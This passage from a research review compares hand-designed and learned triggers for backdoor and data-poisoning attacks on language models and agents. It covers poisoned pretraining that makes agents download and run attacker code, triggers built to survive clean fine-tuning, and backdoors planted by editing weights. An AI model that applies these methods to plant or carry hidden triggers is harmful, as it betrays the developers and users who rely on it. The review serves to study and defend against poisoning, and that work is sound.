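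The fine-tuning experiment doesn't test what happens when a developer adds far more refusals, which would compete with the backdoor more directly than harmless instructions do. The extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, and the number of harmful requests paired with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples.

The figure of 250 is also specific to this attack, because gibberish is an easy payload: almost any nonsense will do. The researchers did not look for the exact threshold between 100 and 250. They also didn't put the pretrained models through realistic post-training, so we can't tell whether the backdoor would survive in a finished chatbot.

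We also can't infer from a near-constant count how a learned trigger would perform. If a gradient search found a string that needed only 50 documents at every model size, that count would also be near-constant. The study only indirectly weakens the case for learned triggers, because 250 documents may already be so few that an attacker has little reason to reduce the number.

### Three arbitrary words

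Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, tested more directly whether the choice of word matters. They placed one of three triggers at the end of a prompt: "make", "xylophone" or a rare Chinese character. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, 5 to 250 of them poisoned.

Each poisoned example paired a harmful request plus the trigger with the one-word reply "Sure", so the training data contained no harmful answers. An equal number of harmful requests without the trigger were paired with refusals. The rest of the data was harmless.

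With about 50 poisoned examples, the models began nearly every answer to a triggered request with "Sure", and often continued with harmful content absent from the fine-tuning data. The attack success rate levelled off at around 60 to 80%. Without the trigger, the smaller model's rate stayed below 15%. Dataset size, model size and the choice of trigger made little difference.

With fewer than 100 poisoned examples, however, the share of "Sure" answers to prompts without the trigger varied more for "make" than for the two rare triggers. This may be a mild case of the accidental activation that Kurita and colleagues warned about.

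These results support the view that an arbitrary word is enough, but they can't rule out modest differences between triggers. Tan and colleagues report the median of three runs per configuration, tested on 100 prompts, and ASR varied considerably between runs. None of their three triggers was learned.

The payload was also partly in place before the attack. A Llama model can already produce harmful content, so the attack mostly has to stop it from refusing. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to answer "Sure" almost every time but ended its response there, and the attack success rate was close to zero. A better trigger would hardly have helped, since the existing one already produced the trained response.

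Tan and colleagues contrast their arbitrary words with the gradient-optimised triggers of Kong and others, who had achieved an attack success rate of only about 10% with a plain "Sure". But Kong and others got that result with harmless questions. When Tan and colleagues also removed all harmful requests from the training data, the 1-billion-parameter Llama reached only about 20%, compared with 5% without the trigger.

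The jump to 80% therefore seems to come mainly from putting harmful requests into the poisoned examples, so it doesn't show that optimisation was unnecessary under the stricter condition. But the improvement Kong and others achieved cannot be credited to the optimised trigger alone, because they also replaced the plain "Sure" with longer answers.

### Length as the trigger

A trigger doesn't require any change to the text. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input in tokens as the trigger. Language models need information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and this also reveals how long the input is.

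In the basic attack, the attacker finds or writes coherent texts of the right length and gives them a false label. The trigger can be an exact length, a range or a minimum. With 90 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 91.43%, plus or minus 8.49 points, and it approached 100% when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the data. The baseline for these figures in the news-classification task is about 25%, because the target label was one of four topics and a clean model gave it to about a quarter of the test articles.

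To find out what the model had learned, Wen and colleagues took one whose backdoor activated at 90 tokens or more, gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens, and changed only the tokens' position numbers. Adding the same amount to every position had no effect. Doubling the distance between positions raised the share of articles given the target label from 24.2% to 81.7%, and tripling it raised the share to 100%. The model had learned to respond to the distances between tokens, although the attacker had only selected texts by length.

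This is strong evidence that training can find a usable signal without help, though some signals are harder to use than others. Inputs just short of the target length partly activated the backdoor. Honest articles can also be as long as the trigger requires, whereas no honest review contains "cf". When the researchers added 100 articles of the trigger length with correct labels, the ASR of the exact-length trigger fell from 96.88% to 78.12%. A minimum-length trigger still reached 94.90%.

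The researchers also tried to build a backdoor that required both "cf" and a minimum length. The word tended to dominate the length signal, so they had to add examples close to the length limit. A model may therefore learn one feature much more easily than another, even if it can distinguish both, and a search could in principle find the easier ones.

### An ordinary question as the trigger

The length attack still depends on false labels. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presents ProAttack, which avoids both false labels and odd text. It applies to classifiers that receive each text with a prompt, such as a question about its sentiment. Some examples of the target class get one wording of the prompt, and all other examples get another. Every label stays correct, but the model can learn that the first wording always comes with the target class.

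With 1,000 poisoned training reviews on SST-2, ProAttack reached a 100% attack success rate on BERT and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The learned word substitutions of *Turn the Combination Lock* reached 97.2%, with clean accuracy about three points lower, even though that attack was allowed to use false labels. The two attacks nearly tied on a news dataset.

In this rare case, a hand-designed trigger matched a learned one under an apparently harder condition. But with over 14% of the training set poisoned, nearly every attack in the comparison did well on SST-2, so a three-point lead is weak evidence. The learned substitutions were also designed mainly for stealth.

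ProAttack also worked with very small training sets, but some of these results are hard to interpret. XLNet, another language model of the period, had an ASR of 100% after training on 32 reviews, ten of them poisoned, but it classified only 53.65% of ordinary reviews correctly. SST-2 contains about equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a model that labeled almost every review positive would produce both figures.

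The attack by Zhao and colleagues also assumes that the attacker can set the prompts for the clean examples as well as the poisoned ones, which someone who contributes only part of a dataset could not do. According to *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024), parts of the trigger prompt, or prompts similar to it, can also activate the backdoor. Some of these are commonly used for the task, so an ordinary user could activate it by accident.

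Research on images offers a more direct argument against optimisation. *Checkerboard* (2026) says that many effective clean-label attacks rely on learning or optimisation, and presents one that instead calculates its trigger from a formula, without a surrogate model or any training data. The paper reports that this attack consistently outperformed earlier clean-label attacks that also limit how much a picture may change. The result may not carry over to language models, because an attacker can't add a faint pattern to a sentence as he can to a picture.

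### Making an agent run a command

A wrong label, gibberish and a missing refusal are fairly simple payloads. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder one on agents, which here are language models whose output a computer runs as terminal commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker.

The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. One trigger was a string of unusual punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could occur naturally in a user's request.

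They also compared two ways of teaching the backdoor. Some documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a technical note. Others were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. The table gives the ASR in per cent for the 4-billion-parameter agent after all its training.

| Trigger | Form of the poisoned documents | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
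| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File path | Statements of fact | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| File path | Sample conversations | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | Statements of fact | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Rare string | Sample conversations | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The headline figure of about 92% counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. This is a generous measure, because a prompt that produced the command in only 7% of attempts would still have about a 90% chance of counting as a success. Hu and colleagues argue that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is a fair way to estimate the danger, but the 50.9% success rate for a single attempt is the figure to compare with other attacks.

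The attack succeeded more often on larger models. For the path trigger and statements of fact, the success rate was 13.1% on the smallest model and 51.9% on the middle one, again counting one success in 32 attempts as enough. Clean models never produced the command, so the poison caused the behaviour.

Both triggers are hand-designed. The researchers chose the triggers, the payload and the form of the documents, and did not use gradient search or a trained model's scores to improve them. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the poisoned documents, on a wide range of topics and in many styles, much as AutoBackdoor's agent wrote its training examples.

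The experiment is good evidence that a human idea can produce a backdoor that survives an entire clean training pipeline. It gives much less support to the claim that any recognisable trigger will work, because the rare string, a standard hand-designed choice, worked poorly. Changing the form of the documents made an even larger difference than changing the trigger.

The comparison between the triggers isn't quite fair, however. The test prompts for the path trigger asked the agent to set up software, where running a downloaded script is a natural step. The researchers excluded such requests from the test prompts for the rare string. They also report no test of the same set-up requests with other companies' paths, so it's unclear how much the company's name contributes to the 92.7%.

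The amount of poison is a more serious problem for the argument. Since 0.01% of the data was 50,000 documents, 0.1% must have been about 500,000. In the five runs with 250 documents, none of the finished agents produced the command. With 2,500 documents, the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the largest model, and on only 0.07% of individual attempts.

The number Souly and colleagues found for gibberish therefore does not apply to this attack. The harder payload, the long post-training, or both could be responsible. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that a small number of poisoned examples is enough when the attacker poisons an agent's fine-tuning data, which suggests that the stage of training matters.

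### The reply from advocates of learning

Advocates of learned triggers can accept most of these results but object that few compare the two kinds of trigger. Souly et al., Tan et al. and Hu et al. tested only fixed triggers. Most direct comparisons come from the inventors of learned attacks. Examples are Qiang et al.'s test of "cf" and the fixed-trigger baseline for P-Trojan, an attack designed to survive later training.

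A learned trigger can't do much better than a fixed one that already succeeds nearly every time, so the comparison is informative only where the fixed trigger struggles. Forty examples with the fixed trigger "cf" had almost no effect on Flan-T5, while a learned trigger worked well. A learned trigger might also have succeeded with the 100 documents that were too few for Souly and colleagues, or done much better than the rare string's 10.5%, but those experiments didn't include one.

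The objection that the payloads are easy is also fair. Hu and colleagues' command is harder to install than gibberish, but it is still a fixed string that the model can memorise. They acknowledge that they don't know whether an attacker could also plant lasting behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as subtle flaws written to suit each program.

Harder payloads do not necessarily favour learned triggers, though. GPT-3.5-turbo detected Tan and colleagues' trigger almost perfectly but still did not give the harmful answer. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the same file-path trigger went from 3.2% to 92.7% when the documents changed. When the payload is the difficult part, an attacker may gain more by improving the poisoned examples, as Muhamed and colleagues did, than by searching for a better trigger.

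## Whether a learned trigger adds success, and what access it takes

The few experiments that compare a learned trigger with a hand-designed one often also change something else, such as the labels, the wording of the examples or the payload. If the learned trigger's success rate is then twenty points higher, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from learning the trigger.

### What a fair test keeps the same

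A fair test of a learned trigger against a hand-designed one uses the same examples, trigger position, payload and training for both. In *Efficient Trigger Word Insertion*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a trigger word works better in a fixed place than in a random one, and that the start of a text is usually best. Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested learned triggers of two, four and eight tokens in *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations* (which has also appeared as *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs*), and the longer ones worked better. An eight-token learned trigger may therefore beat a single rare word just because it is longer.

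A test can show whether a learned trigger adds success only if the poison budget is low enough that the hand-designed trigger sometimes fails. The best tests use several budgets and report how many poisoned examples each trigger needs to reach a given success rate, such as 80%.

Each comparison also needs several random seeds and several sets of poisoned examples. In the experiments by Muhamed and colleagues, the attack success rate (ASR) depended so much on which examples carried the trigger that either trigger could score higher in a single run. The search for a trigger is also partly random, so researchers should run it several times and report the average ASR of the triggers it finds, because the best one may have scored highest by chance.

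A fair comparison should also allow more than one attempt at a hand-designed trigger. A gradient search tries many candidates, but Qiang and colleagues tested only one rare word, "cf". The best of ten words chosen by a person would be harder to beat than a single word.

### Subtracting what the trigger does by itself

The last control, missing from Qiang and colleagues' tables, is to test both triggers on an unpoisoned model. This model should go through the same fine-tuning as the victim, but on the original versions of the poisoned examples.

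Suppose researchers attach each trigger to 100 negative reviews and count how many the model labels "positive". The numbers are invented.

| Trigger | Clean model | Poisoned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-designed | 4 | 70 |
| Learned | 30 | 85 |

The learned trigger leads by 15 reviews on the poisoned model. Simple subtraction reverses the order, because poisoning added 66 reviews for the hand-designed trigger and only 55 for the learned one. But the learned trigger had only 70 reviews left to flip, while the other had 96. A better measure is the share of the remaining reviews that poisoning flipped:

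r = (p − c) / (100 − c)

Here c is the count on the clean model and p is the count on the poisoned one. The result is 69% (66/96) for the hand-designed trigger and 79% (55/70) for the learned one.

We can therefore split the lead into two parts. If poisoning had flipped only 69% of the remaining reviews with the learned trigger, the total would have been 30 + 0.69 × 70, or about 78. So about 8 of the 15 reviews come from the clean model's existing bias, and about 7 from the poison working better with this trigger. This calculation assumes that poisoning doesn't undo any of the earlier flips, which researchers can check review by review.

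An attacker benefits from all 15, but the distinction matters to a developer, because removing every poisoned example would still leave a word that flips 30 reviews in 100.

### Reinforcing a weakness the model already has

Zeng and colleagues ran this control on BERT. They searched a clean model for words that pushed it towards the target label, then used the same words as triggers in poisoned data. For the positive label on SST-2 film reviews, the search found "stunning", "brilliant" and "beautifully". For the sports label in a four-topic news dataset, the results included "FIFA" and "WNBA". Even without poisoning, placing such a word at the start of a text raised the ASR by about 28 points on SST-2 and 15 points on the news articles.

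Zeng and colleagues call these sensitivities natural flaws and argue that poisoning works by strengthening them. The idea comes from image attacks, where researchers found patterns that mislead a clean network and then used them as triggers.

The extended version of this work, *Large Language Models are Good Attackers*, named the attack EST-Bad. The attacker controls only the training data, so they search for a trigger word using a surrogate model trained on clean examples. The objective is nearly the same as GBTL's, but the loss covers only inputs from outside the target class. ChatGPT then works the chosen word into each review so that the review reads naturally.

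EST-Bad also selects which reviews to poison by measuring how much the inserted trigger changes a review's representation in a clean model. If the attacker uses false labels, he picks the reviews that change least. The poisoned review then has almost the same representation as the original but the opposite label, so the model has to rely on the trigger to tell them apart. With correct labels, he picks the reviews that change most, because the original text already predicts the label and the model could learn from that text instead of the trigger.

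Early attacks with learned triggers achieved high success rates with few poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues report an ASR of about 80% on SST-2 with ten falsely labelled reviews out of 6,920. It rose to 90.19% when they also selected the reviews through repeated rounds of training. On the news dataset, ten articles out of 120,000 gave 97.35%. Poisoning must account for most of this, since the learned words added only about 15 points on the clean model. With correct labels, the attack needed about 100 reviews to reach 93.46% on SST-2.

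The learned words clearly outperformed "cf" with the fewest poisoned examples, but all the triggers approached 100% success as the number of poisoned examples grew. This is consistent with the argument that a better trigger mainly reduces how many poisoned examples an attack needs.

Words that misled the clean model more often also tended to make stronger backdoors. GBTL assumes this relationship, but Qiang and colleagues did not test it. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks because the final ASR includes reviews that the word would have flipped without poisoning. Even if poisoning worked equally well with every word, flipping half of the remaining reviews, a word that started at an ASR of 5% would end at 52.5%, and one that started at 35% would end at 67.5%.

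Finding these words also probably didn't require gradients. A person asked for a strongly positive word might well suggest "brilliant", and most sports fans could name FIFA. The hand-designed triggers in the experiment were meaningless strings such as "cf" and "bb", so the comparison mainly shows that a word related to the target label works better than a meaningless one.

An ordinary word used as a trigger could activate the backdoor by accident, but the measured loss in clean accuracy was small. In the later paper's tests with false labels, clean accuracy on SST-2 was 90.6% with the learned word and 90.4% with a rare one. With correct labels, it was 90.0% with the learned word and 91.0% with the rare one. The backdoor could still cause errors on the few negative reviews that happen to contain the trigger, since these would barely change the averages.

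### A learned trigger for chat models

Kong and colleagues tested learned triggers on larger, safety-trained models. The backdoor was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, and the search minimised

L(t) = −(1/K) Σᵢ log P(y | t + xᵢ),

where t is the trigger, xᵢ is one of K harmful requests, and y is an opening that signals agreement. P is the probability that LLaMA-3-8B gives to this opening before any poisoning. The search method was the greedy coordinate gradient of Zou and others. The researchers then fine-tuned four models on 500 examples each, 50 of them poisoned.

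To find out what the search contributed, they replaced the learned trigger with a random one and kept the rest of the attack. The random trigger had a lower ASR on all four models. Gradient search without poisoned fine-tuning also worked less well than the two together. These tests cover three of the four cells in the invented table above. The fourth, a random trigger on a clean model, is probably close to the 4% of harmful requests that the clean LLaMA model answered with no trigger.

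This is fairly good evidence that the search helps, but it is hard to say how much. Kong and colleagues show the comparison only as a chart and don't state whether the random trigger was as long as the learned one. They write that manually crafted triggers perform insufficiently, but their ablation doesn't include any.

Their main comparison does include hand-designed triggers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that LLaMA-3-8B answered, with GPT-4o as the judge. For the last two columns, the researchers added refusals of harmful requests to the fine-tuning data.

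| Trigger | Trigger absent | Trigger present | Trigger absent, refusals added | Trigger present, refusals added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made-up word | 70.0 | 75.0 | 5.0 | 61.7 |
| Fixed date phrase | 72.5 | 70.0 | 0.8 | 60.0 |
| Fixed topic phrase | 73.3 | 72.5 | 0.0 | 63.3 |
| All three together | 72.5 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| Learned trigger | 11.7 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 81.7 |

The made-up word had an ASR of 75%, but the same model answered 70% of requests without it, so the trigger added only 5 percentage points. The harmful answers in the poisoned data for the first four rows had damaged the model's safety training in general. When the data included refusals, the hand-designed triggers became real backdoors.

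In the last column, the learned trigger leads by 15 to 22 points. With 120 requests in the test set, chance could move each figure by 7 to 9 points either way, so the lead is probably real. But the learned trigger was paired with harmless poisoned examples and the others with harmful ones, so the table compares whole attacks rather than triggers alone. The size of the lead also depends on the judge. Under a simpler rule-based check, the learned trigger scored 97.5% and the date phrase 90.8%, a lead of about 7 points.

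When a safety filter screened the training data, the ASR of the learned-trigger attack rose from 79.2% to 86.7% on LLaMA-3-8B but fell from 77.5% to 69.2% on GLM-4-9B. Much of this change may be variation between runs, because the poisoned examples were harmless by design and the filter was unlikely to remove many of them.

The form of the answers seems to have mattered more than the trigger. Replacing the one-word agreement with longer answers raised the attack success rate on LLaMA-3-8B from 12.5% to 79.2%. The description suggests that both versions used the same learned trigger. If so, even an optimised trigger achieves little when the poisoned examples are badly chosen.

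### Why findings on model size conflict

If hand-designed triggers fail more often on larger models, learned triggers become more useful on the models that people deploy. The evidence is mixed. The fixed trigger used as P-Trojan's baseline was less effective on a larger model, and "cf" did slightly worse on LLaMA2-13b than on LLaMA2-7b. But in Hu and colleagues' study of agents, the attack succeeded far more often on larger models.

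P-Trojan's baseline poisons a pretrained model during fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues poison pretraining itself. A larger pretrained model may need only small changes to learn a new task, so each poisoned example may change it less. A model trained from scratch has no established behaviour that the poison must override.

The poisoning budgets also differed greatly. Every model in Hu and colleagues' study, regardless of size, saw about 500,000 poisoned documents. Larger models generally learn more from the same text, so with this much poison they should also learn the backdoor better. In fine-tuning, where an attacker may have only a few dozen examples, success can depend on the number and size of the model's updates. Developers often choose these settings separately for each model size, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

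The payload may explain more than either of these. Hu and colleagues' most successful documents described the link between trigger and command as a fact, and the agent had to turn that description into an action. A larger model is probably better at this, whatever the trigger. A one-word label doesn't require this skill, so a small model can learn it as easily as a large one.

Model size made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues. To settle whether it matters, researchers would have to test the same trigger, payload and number of poisoned examples on several sizes of one model, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

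### What the attacker has to see

Learning a trigger takes information about a model, and attackers differ in how much they can get. In white-box learning, the attacker computes gradients on the victim model instead of on a surrogate. In black-box learning, the attacker can only send inputs to the victim and see its outputs. Papers use these terms differently. For example, Kong and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who works with a surrogate.

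In a black-box search, the attacker changes the trigger, queries the model, and keeps the change if the payload becomes more likely. This is much slower than using gradients, because the attacker has to query the model for each candidate. If the service returns text without probabilities, the attacker may be unable to tell a bad trigger from one that almost works.

An attacker who wants to poison pretraining can't query the victim model or compute its gradients, because it doesn't exist yet when he writes the poison. He has to use a surrogate, perhaps an earlier model from the same developer.

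White-box access is easier to get when a company fine-tunes a model that anybody can download. The attacker can download the same model and search on the weights the company will start from, without access to the company's systems. He still won't know the rest of the training data or the settings, but GBTL and Kong and colleagues' search both use the model as it is before poisoning, so the starting weights are most of what he needs. The objection that gradient attacks require unrealistic access is therefore much weaker for fine-tuned open models than for models trained privately from scratch.

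Some developers keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune the model through an online service. Attackers can test poisoned data by training their own copy through that service. Muhamed and colleagues did this with Kimi-K2.5, though they were selecting poisoned examples rather than a trigger.

### Whether a trigger learned on one model works on another

Researchers dispute how well strings found with gradients transfer, even when no poisoning is involved. Zou and others described their strings as universal and transferable, but Meade and others disagreed in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*.

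Transfer matters less for poisoning than for attacks on a finished model. An attack on a finished model fails if its string doesn't transfer. In a poisoning attack, the victim model trains on the trigger, so a learned trigger that loses its advantage still works like an arbitrary one, and arbitrary triggers often succeed. A high ASR on a second model therefore doesn't prove that the advantage transferred. Showing transfer requires the learned trigger to have a higher ASR on that model than an arbitrary trigger of the same length.

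Kong and colleagues' ablation meets most of this condition. They learned a trigger on LLaMA-3-8B and used it to poison Qwen-2.5-7B, GLM-4-9B and InternLM-3-8B. It beat a random trigger on all three. Because these models come from different developers, this is stronger evidence than the transfer Qiang and colleagues found between two sizes of LLaMA2.

Zeng and colleagues also describe the transfer of their trigger words as promising. The later paper tests transfer on ALBERT and DistilBERT, both close relatives of the BERT model used in the search. Transfer would be unsurprising for words like "stunning", because almost any sentiment model learns to associate them with praise. A strange string of tokens has no such shared meaning, so its effect may depend more on the details of one model.

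The triggers that transfer most reliably may be words with an obvious connection to the payload, which are also the easiest for a person to guess. That would weaken the case for learned triggers. Gradients would be most useful for finding triggers that nobody would guess but that still work on an unfamiliar model. Kong and colleagues' result suggests that this is possible, but they used a single surrogate and did not compare the trigger with the best one a person could choose.

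### When the attacker controls the model

Every search for a trigger word has to choose from a fixed vocabulary, which limits how effective the trigger can be. Zeng and colleagues found that an embedding optimised without having to match a real word made a clean BERT model give the target label almost 100% of the time, while the real words nearest to it were far less effective. For the news dataset, some of the nearest entries were unused placeholders in BERT's vocabulary that don't correspond to any word.

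An attacker who publishes the model can use such an embedding, but one who only contributes text can't, because no text produces it. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes a malicious provider who controls all the training data and the whole training process, and releases the finished model for others to use.

The attack has three stages. The provider first keeps the model's weights fixed and optimises an embedding, which Yan and colleagues call a soft trigger, so that adding it to an input produces the payload. The loss has one term for the payload, one that penalises the trigger for moving the input's embeddings too far, and one that keeps the output stable when the trigger changes slightly. Next, the provider trains the model on the soft trigger, with further constraints that make the internal representations of triggered inputs resemble those of clean ones. Finally, the provider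 changes the embeddings of ordinary words to match the soft trigger, so that each of these words activates the backdoor.

This makes it easy to add triggers. Yan and colleagues give the example of "truck", which American users often type, while British users would write "lorry". With ordinary data poisoning, the attacker would need new poisoned examples and more training to add the second word. With EmbedX, the attacker only has to adjust the embedding of "lorry". They report success rates near 100% in an average of 0.53 seconds. That time presumably covers linking a new word and not the earlier training. They tested four language models and six languages.

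The result shows how effective optimisation can be when the attacker doesn't have to express the trigger in text. It isn't evidence that learned triggers are better than "cf", because an attacker who only adds "cf" to a dataset has far less access.

An attacker who controls a model's weights may not need to train it on poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up each layer of a network. The technique, called Lazarus, involves no retraining. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the researchers chose neurons that were rarely active and changed them to recognise a trigger and force the model to output an attacker's command. In one example, a change of date activated the backdoor during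 a routine task.

An attacker who can download the weights of the victim's base model but can only add data to its training therefore has a reason to search for a good trigger. If the attacker can also edit the model that people will use, more direct methods are available.

### How poisoned data and models reach users

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how attackers can hijack coding agents through the post-training supply chain, which is the datasets and models that developers take from others for fine-tuning and preference tuning. An attacker can poison a dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). Either can let the attacker run a program on someone else's computer, which is called remote code execution.

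An attacker who poisons a dataset may not know which model the developer will train on it, so he needs a trigger that works on several. To build agents, developers increasingly record a strong model working on live websites and train a cheaper one on the recordings. Text that an attacker plants on a site can then end up in the training data without anyone publishing a dataset.

An attacker who poisons a checkpoint has already trained or edited the model and can test the backdoor before releasing it. He may not need to persuade anyone to download a model from a stranger. For Lazarus, Microsoft notes that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give an attacker access to a company's own weights. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

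A developer who downloads a poisoned checkpoint may fine-tune it on clean data before using it, which could weaken or erase the backdoor. So even an attacker who built the model has to plan for training he can't control.

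## Whether learned triggers survive later clean training

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) introduces P-Trojan, an attack that searches for a trigger meant to survive later clean training. They report an attack success rate (ASR) of 99 to 100% after two rounds of clean fine-tuning that mostly erased a backdoor with a fixed trigger.

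### Why clean training can erase a backdoor

Clean training weakens the backdoor linking the trigger "cf" to the label "positive", even though honest reviews don't contradict that link, because the model has no separate weights for the backdoor. The weights that turn "cf" into "positive" also help the model process ordinary text, so adjusting them for ordinary text changes the response to "cf" too.

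Kurita and colleagues estimated this side effect with the same one-step approximation that Wallace and colleagues used to design poison. If g_c is the gradient of the clean loss and g_b that of the backdoor loss, a clean step with learning rate η changes the backdoor loss by about

−η g_b · g_c.

Suppose the model has two weights, the clean gradient g_c is (1, 0) and the learning rate η is 0.1. For a trigger whose backdoor gradient g_b is (3, 4), the dot product of the two gradients is 3, so the clean step lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.3 and strengthens the backdoor. For a trigger with g_b = (−4, 3), the dot product is −4, so the step raises the loss by about 0.4 and weakens the backdoor. Both backdoor gradients have length 5, so the difference comes entirely from their direction. For a third trigger with g_b = (0, 5), the dot product is zero and the clean step leaves the backdoor roughly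 unchanged.

Clean training also changes some weights less than others. The embedding of a rare trigger word barely changes because the word seldom appears, though later layers can still stop responding to it. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) argues that fine-tuning erases backdoors in the later layers, and proposes planting them in the first layers instead.

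### How P-Trojan chooses a trigger

Kurita and colleagues kept the trigger fixed and trained the weights so that the two gradients would not conflict. Cui and colleagues keep the weights fixed and search for the trigger that maximises the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

cos(g_b, g_c) = g_b · g_c / (‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖)

In the example above, the cosines are 0.6, −0.8 and 0. The attacker calculates g_c by averaging the gradient over clean examples of some task, such as sentiment classification. He calculates g_b the same way, after adding the trigger to the end of each prompt and replacing the correct answers with the payload. He takes both gradients with respect to the token representations in the model's last layer, which takes much less computation than using billions of weights.

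The search works much like GBTL's, but it scores candidates by the cosine and can change several trigger tokens at once. Unlike GBTL's loss, the cosine does not measure how likely the payload already is. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on clean and poisoned examples in the usual way.

P-Trojan, by Cui and colleagues, takes part of its idea from *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020), an attack on image classifiers that matches gradient directions. Bouaziz and colleagues later matched gradient directions for text. P-Trojan instead matches the backdoor's gradient to the gradient of the developer's own task, so that the developer's training will reinforce the backdoor.

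### What the mathematical bound assumes

Cui and colleagues support the method with a bound on the backdoor loss L_b after clean training has moved the weights by a distance of at most Δ:

L_b(after) ≤ L_b(before) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG · cos(g_b, g_c)

Here β limits how sharply the loss can curve, G is the maximum size of the last-layer gradients, and υ is a constant that converts those gradients into gradients for the weights. A larger cosine lowers the bound. Cui and colleagues conclude that if the gradients are perfectly aligned, clean training cannot raise the backdoor loss. Even if the bound is right, that conclusion holds only when Δ is at most 2υG/β, because the squared term is larger than the last term when Δ exceeds that value.

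The proof also assumes that the weights move directly down the gradient of the clean task, so it covers further training on that task but not later training on mathematics or code. It uses the same conversion from last-layer gradients to weight gradients for clean and triggered prompts, although these are different inputs.

A more serious problem is that the last term contains the largest possible gradient, but a guarantee would need the smallest. Once a model has learned a backdoor well, the backdoor loss is close to zero and its gradient is usually small, so alignment may help much less than the formula implies. The argument for P-Trojan therefore rests mainly on its experiments. *BadCLIP++* (2026) derives a related theoretical result for models that match images with text, also under special conditions.

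The published cosines don't fully fit the explanation either. On the smallest model, the cosine was 0.60 for P-Trojan's trigger and 0.20 for a fixed one. Cui and colleagues say that 0.20 indicates a conflict between the two tasks, but if both cosines are positive, clean training should strengthen both backdoors. Instead, the fixed trigger's attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The last-layer cosine may be a poor substitute for the cosine between weight gradients, or the alignment may disappear as training goes on. *BadGCL* (2026), which attacks models of graphs rather than text, also argues that an average cosine ignores how the two gradients vary together from batch to batch.

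### Three triggers under the same training

Cui and colleagues compared a fixed string of rare tokens, a trigger optimised for low loss on the payload (a short refusal to answer), and P-Trojan's gradient-aligned trigger. All three had the same length, number of training steps and share of poisoned examples. The researchers poisoned two Qwen2.5 models and a LLaMA3.2 model on SST-2 film reviews, then fine-tuned them first on clean SST-2 data and later on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (MBPP).

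The table gives the ASR in per cent. The BadEdit attack changes the model's weights directly instead of training on poisoned data.

| Model | Attack | At release | After clean SST-2 | After mathematics and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Fixed trigger | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Optimised for loss | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadEdit | 69 | 48 | 51 |
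| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Fixed trigger | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Optimised for loss | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadEdit | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Fixed trigger | 87 | 4 | 2 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Optimised for loss | 100 | 77 | 29 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadEdit | 49 | 53 | 55 |

The two learned triggers were equally successful at release, but after the first round of clean training on Qwen2.5-1.5B, one trigger's success rate fell to 4% while the other's stayed at 100%. On the other two models, the less durable trigger outlasted the fixed one in the first round but had lost most of its effect by the end. Learning a trigger therefore doesn't make it last unless the search optimises for something that helps it do so. GBTL's triggers may fade too, because its search minimises the same kind of loss as the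 one that produced the less durable trigger.

The fixed trigger was a weak baseline on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a success rate of only 46% at release, even though Cui and colleagues had poisoned 2,000 examples, 40% of the training set. Tan and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned examples to make Llama models answer "Sure" to nearly every request containing an arbitrary trigger. The training settings may not have suited the fixed trigger, and a real attacker would probably have changed them before releasing the model.

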